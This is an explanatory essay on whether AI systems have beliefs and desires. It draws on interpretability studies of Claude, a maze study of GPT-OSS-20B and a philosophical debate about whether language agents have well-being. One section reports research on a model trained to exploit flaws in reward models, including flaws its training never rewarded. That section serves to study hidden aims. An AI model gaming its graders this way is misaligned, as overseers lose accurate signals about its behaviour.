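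1. It uses data from its sensors to update its list of beliefs, and resolves any conflicts between them.
2. It generates desires from its beliefs and current intentions, for example to deliver the parcel and to recharge.
3. It filters out desires that it believes it can't achieve, and adopts some of the others as intentions.
4. It carries out a plan for each intention, usually one that the programmers wrote beforehand.

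The robot can have conflicting desires, such as to deliver the parcel now and to recharge now, but it can't intend both, because its intentions must be consistent.

Whether an entry is a desire depends on how the robot uses it, not on the name of the list it is in. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat "the parcel is in room 12", an entry in its list of desires, as a sensor report. The robot will leave the parcel where it is, because it now acts as if the parcel had already arrived. The programmers can find such an error by reading the program. A trained network has no separate lists, and its developers did not decide which activations would work as beliefs and which as desires, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

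### Features that promote words

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the results by changing activations in the original model. They estimate the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they report are successes.

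In one case, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas, features that promoted naming a capital, and features that promoted saying "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened, but the capital-naming features hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

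The Texas features work like a report, since they depend on what the prompt mentions and combine with other information to determine the answer. The "say Austin" features look more like a command. But a language model works by predicting the next word, so these features could equally represent a forecast that the next word will be "Austin". The two are indistinguishable in ordinary use, because the forecast comes true by causing the model to write the word.

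A single group of features can also carry information and promote an action at the same time. When Claude calculated (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" passed 9 on to the multiplication, but they also pushed Claude towards saying "9". Other features, which represented that the calculation had another step, helped it to answer 27. The signal in the barn had both roles too, but it always linked the same door position to the same act, whereas context can separate the two effects of the features for "4 + 5".

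### Planned rhymes

A rhyme gives better evidence of a goal, because a poet who wants to end a line with a certain word has to prepare for it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. They also influenced words before the rhyme, including "like", which introduced a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

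The researchers found features of this kind in about half of the poems they examined. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the change affected the ending only when they made it at the line break.

"Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but the line could end with only one of them, so they seem closer to the office robot's desires than to its intentions. They could also be forecasts of how a human poet would end the line, since a model that predicts "rabbit" as the ending should also predict earlier words that lead up to it. To tell a plan from a forecast, a researcher could insert words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. A model with a plan might then add words that make "rabbit" fit again, while one with only a forecast should predict a different ending.

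### A hidden aim, or a belief about graders

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the networks that grade a model's answers during training. The model had trained on invented documents that listed the flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then on examples that exploited only some of them.

A feature for the flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same text without the dialogue format. The feature was therefore not just responding to the topic. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. For example, it often added a second rhyme about the poem it had just written. Suppressing features related to the flaws reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

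These results suggest an aim beyond a few learned habits. But the feature might represent a belief about what graders like, while the wish to please them is elsewhere in the network. Suppressing either would stop the model from adding rhymes. The model's use of chocolate looked more like a habit, because most of the influence came from features active for recipes in general. But suppressing the features for the flaws still changed its suggestion for a soup from chocolate to vegetables.

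### Why steering is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher amplifies a model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, asks the model for a recipe, and gets an answer that mentions the bridge. She may have strengthened a judgement (for example, that the bridge is nearby), made the bridge more prominent as a topic, or done the equivalent of telling the model to mention it.

A different question could help distinguish these possibilities. If a tourist in New York asks the model for the nearest famous bridge, a model that judges the Golden Gate Bridge to be nearby should send him there. If the Golden Gate Bridge is only a prominent topic, the model might mention it but still send him to the Brooklyn Bridge. A model following an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge should do so, then return to the tourist's question. Obsessive talk about the bridge is evidence against that instruction, but not against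 an instruction to keep talking about it.

Steering can also remove the evidence needed to answer the question. While the researcher holds the feature at a high value, it can't fall when the model learns that the bridge is far away, or when the model has produced enough text about the bridge. She therefore needs experiments in which the state can change.

### One test upstream and one downstream

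*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) draws on Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. Someone desires *p* if she is inclined to act in ways that would make *p* true if her beliefs were correct. She believes *p* if she is inclined to act in ways that would get her what she wants if *p* and her other beliefs were true. A single action therefore fits many combinations of belief and desire. A woman walking towards a box may think the key is in it and want the key, or think the box is empty and want somewhere to put the key.

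An investigator can separate the two by looking at what changes a state and at what the state does. Suppose a household robot has an internal state *K* with the content that the key is in the box. The *upstream* test asks whether *K* changes with the evidence. The investigator keeps the robot's instructions the same and shows it either a box with the key inside or an empty box:

*E* = *P*(*K* active | it sees the key in the box) − *P*(*K* active | it sees an empty box)

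*E* should be close to 1 if *K* is a judgement and near zero if *K* is a goal. If the robot drops the goal once the key is in the box, *E* should be negative.

The *downstream* test is whether *K* drives action until its content is fulfilled. The investigator puts the key on a table. If *K* is a goal, the robot should carry the key to the box, find another route if a chair is in the way, and stop when it *judges* that the key is inside. If she makes its camera falsely show the key in the box, the robot should stop too early, just as a thermostat turns off the heat too early when its sensor reads two degrees too high.

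| Changes with the evidence? | Drives action until fulfilled? | What *K* may be |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | a judgement |
| No | Yes | a goal |
| Yes | Yes | a state with both roles, like the hen's food call |
| No | No | a supposition, a topic, an idle wish or a stubborn belief |

These are signs rather than definitions, since Martin's belief that his cat is alive fails the upstream test and Nora's wish to have heard Mozart fails the downstream one. The last row is consistent with several possibilities, which an investigator would have to distinguish by other means, such as asking the robot to reason from *K*.

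The tests are harder to apply to a language model, because evidence and instructions both reach it as text. Changing "The door is open" to "Open the door" replaces evidence with an instruction but keeps most of the words. A model can also represent an instruction without adopting it as a goal. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that represent harmful requests and lead it to refuse them. A state that represents what a user wants may therefore be a judgement about the user rather than a goal of the model.

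In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods that match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile on their own. They want researchers to combine these methods with demanding tests of behaviour in a range of realistic settings. The downstream test needs behavioural tests anyway, since an investigator can't see whether a robot would go around a chair until something blocks its way.

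### An agent in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both kinds of evidence in a simple setting. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move to a goal square in a grid, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

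The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

In another set of grids, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked its way to the goal. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

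A person who wants a key only to open a door loses interest in it when there is no door, but the model's attraction to the key didn't fully depend on whether the key was useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction may be a habit, like the other model's preference for chocolate, or a minor goal that competes with the one in the prompt.

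The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before reasoning began. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one.

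This is some evidence that the model often moved sensibly on the basis of an inaccurate map. But a move is often right by luck, since one or two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal. The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves, more than the reconstructed maps did. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced the model's imprecise representation of where things were to one square for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, though this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

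Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. With those, the decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. As the model reasoned, its activations apparently carried less information about the grid and more about what to do next.

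None of these probes found a goal in the sense of the downstream test. The location of the goal square is a fact about the grid, and a model could represent it correctly without trying to get there. The decoded moves are better candidates, but they could be forecasts. The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with those from grids where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing single layers at the positions where the probes had succeeded had no effect. The evidence that the model pursues a goal therefore comes mostly from its behaviour.

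### Do language agents have desires?

A *language agent* combines a language model with a program that stores its observations, goals and plans as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program recorded what happened to the agent, selected the important memories, and gave them to the language model, which wrote a plan for the next day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

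Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of desire imply that this agent wanted to hold a party. It was disposed to act in ways that would bring about the party if its beliefs were true, as Stalnaker's definition requires. Attributing the goal to the agent also explains many conversations that would otherwise seem unconnected, which is what Dennett looks for. Fodor requires an inner sentence with the right content and the right effects, and the agent has one stored in a file in English.

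Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then turn to well-being. According to the *desire-satisfaction theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. The theory explains why a philosopher who wants only peace and quiet, and gets it, seems to have a good life even if it contains little pleasure. If the theory is true and the agent has desires, the agent is better off when the party succeeds and worse off when it is cancelled. They think the possibility that language agents have well-being is serious enough to change how people should treat them, though they don't claim to have proved it.

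Some philosophers reply that desires require feelings. On the *hedonic theory*, someone wants something only if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that she has got it. If language agents can't feel anything, they have no desires in this sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone could want to do her duty without getting pleasure from it, and that we could know that visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. They also argue that well-being doesn't require consciousness, which many people will find harder to accept. They concede that language agents may lack desires if a desire is whatever plays a certain role in the science of the *human* mind, since the agents work so differently from us.

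Chris Heathwood accepts that well-being depends on desires, but counts only those in which a person is *genuinely attracted* to something. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about it. Turning on another radio doesn't seem to improve his life. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might be genuine when a disposition comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals, as the agent's invitations did. This doesn't seem to be enough, because Quinn's man could reason carefully about how to reach as many radios as possible and still find nothing appealing about turning them on.

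It is also unclear whose desire the party would satisfy. According to the file, the agent wants a party, but the language model may treat that line as an instruction about which character to play. If there is a desire here, it seems to belong to the whole agent, including its program and files, rather than to the model.

The files raise a further problem for the claim about well-being. A programmer could add a thousand sentences saying that the agent wants water to be wet. All of these desires would be satisfied, but it is hard to believe that the agent would be better off. A defender of the claim could reply that a sentence in a file counts as a desire only if it guides the agent's actions, and that these sentences wouldn't, because the agent can't make water wetter.
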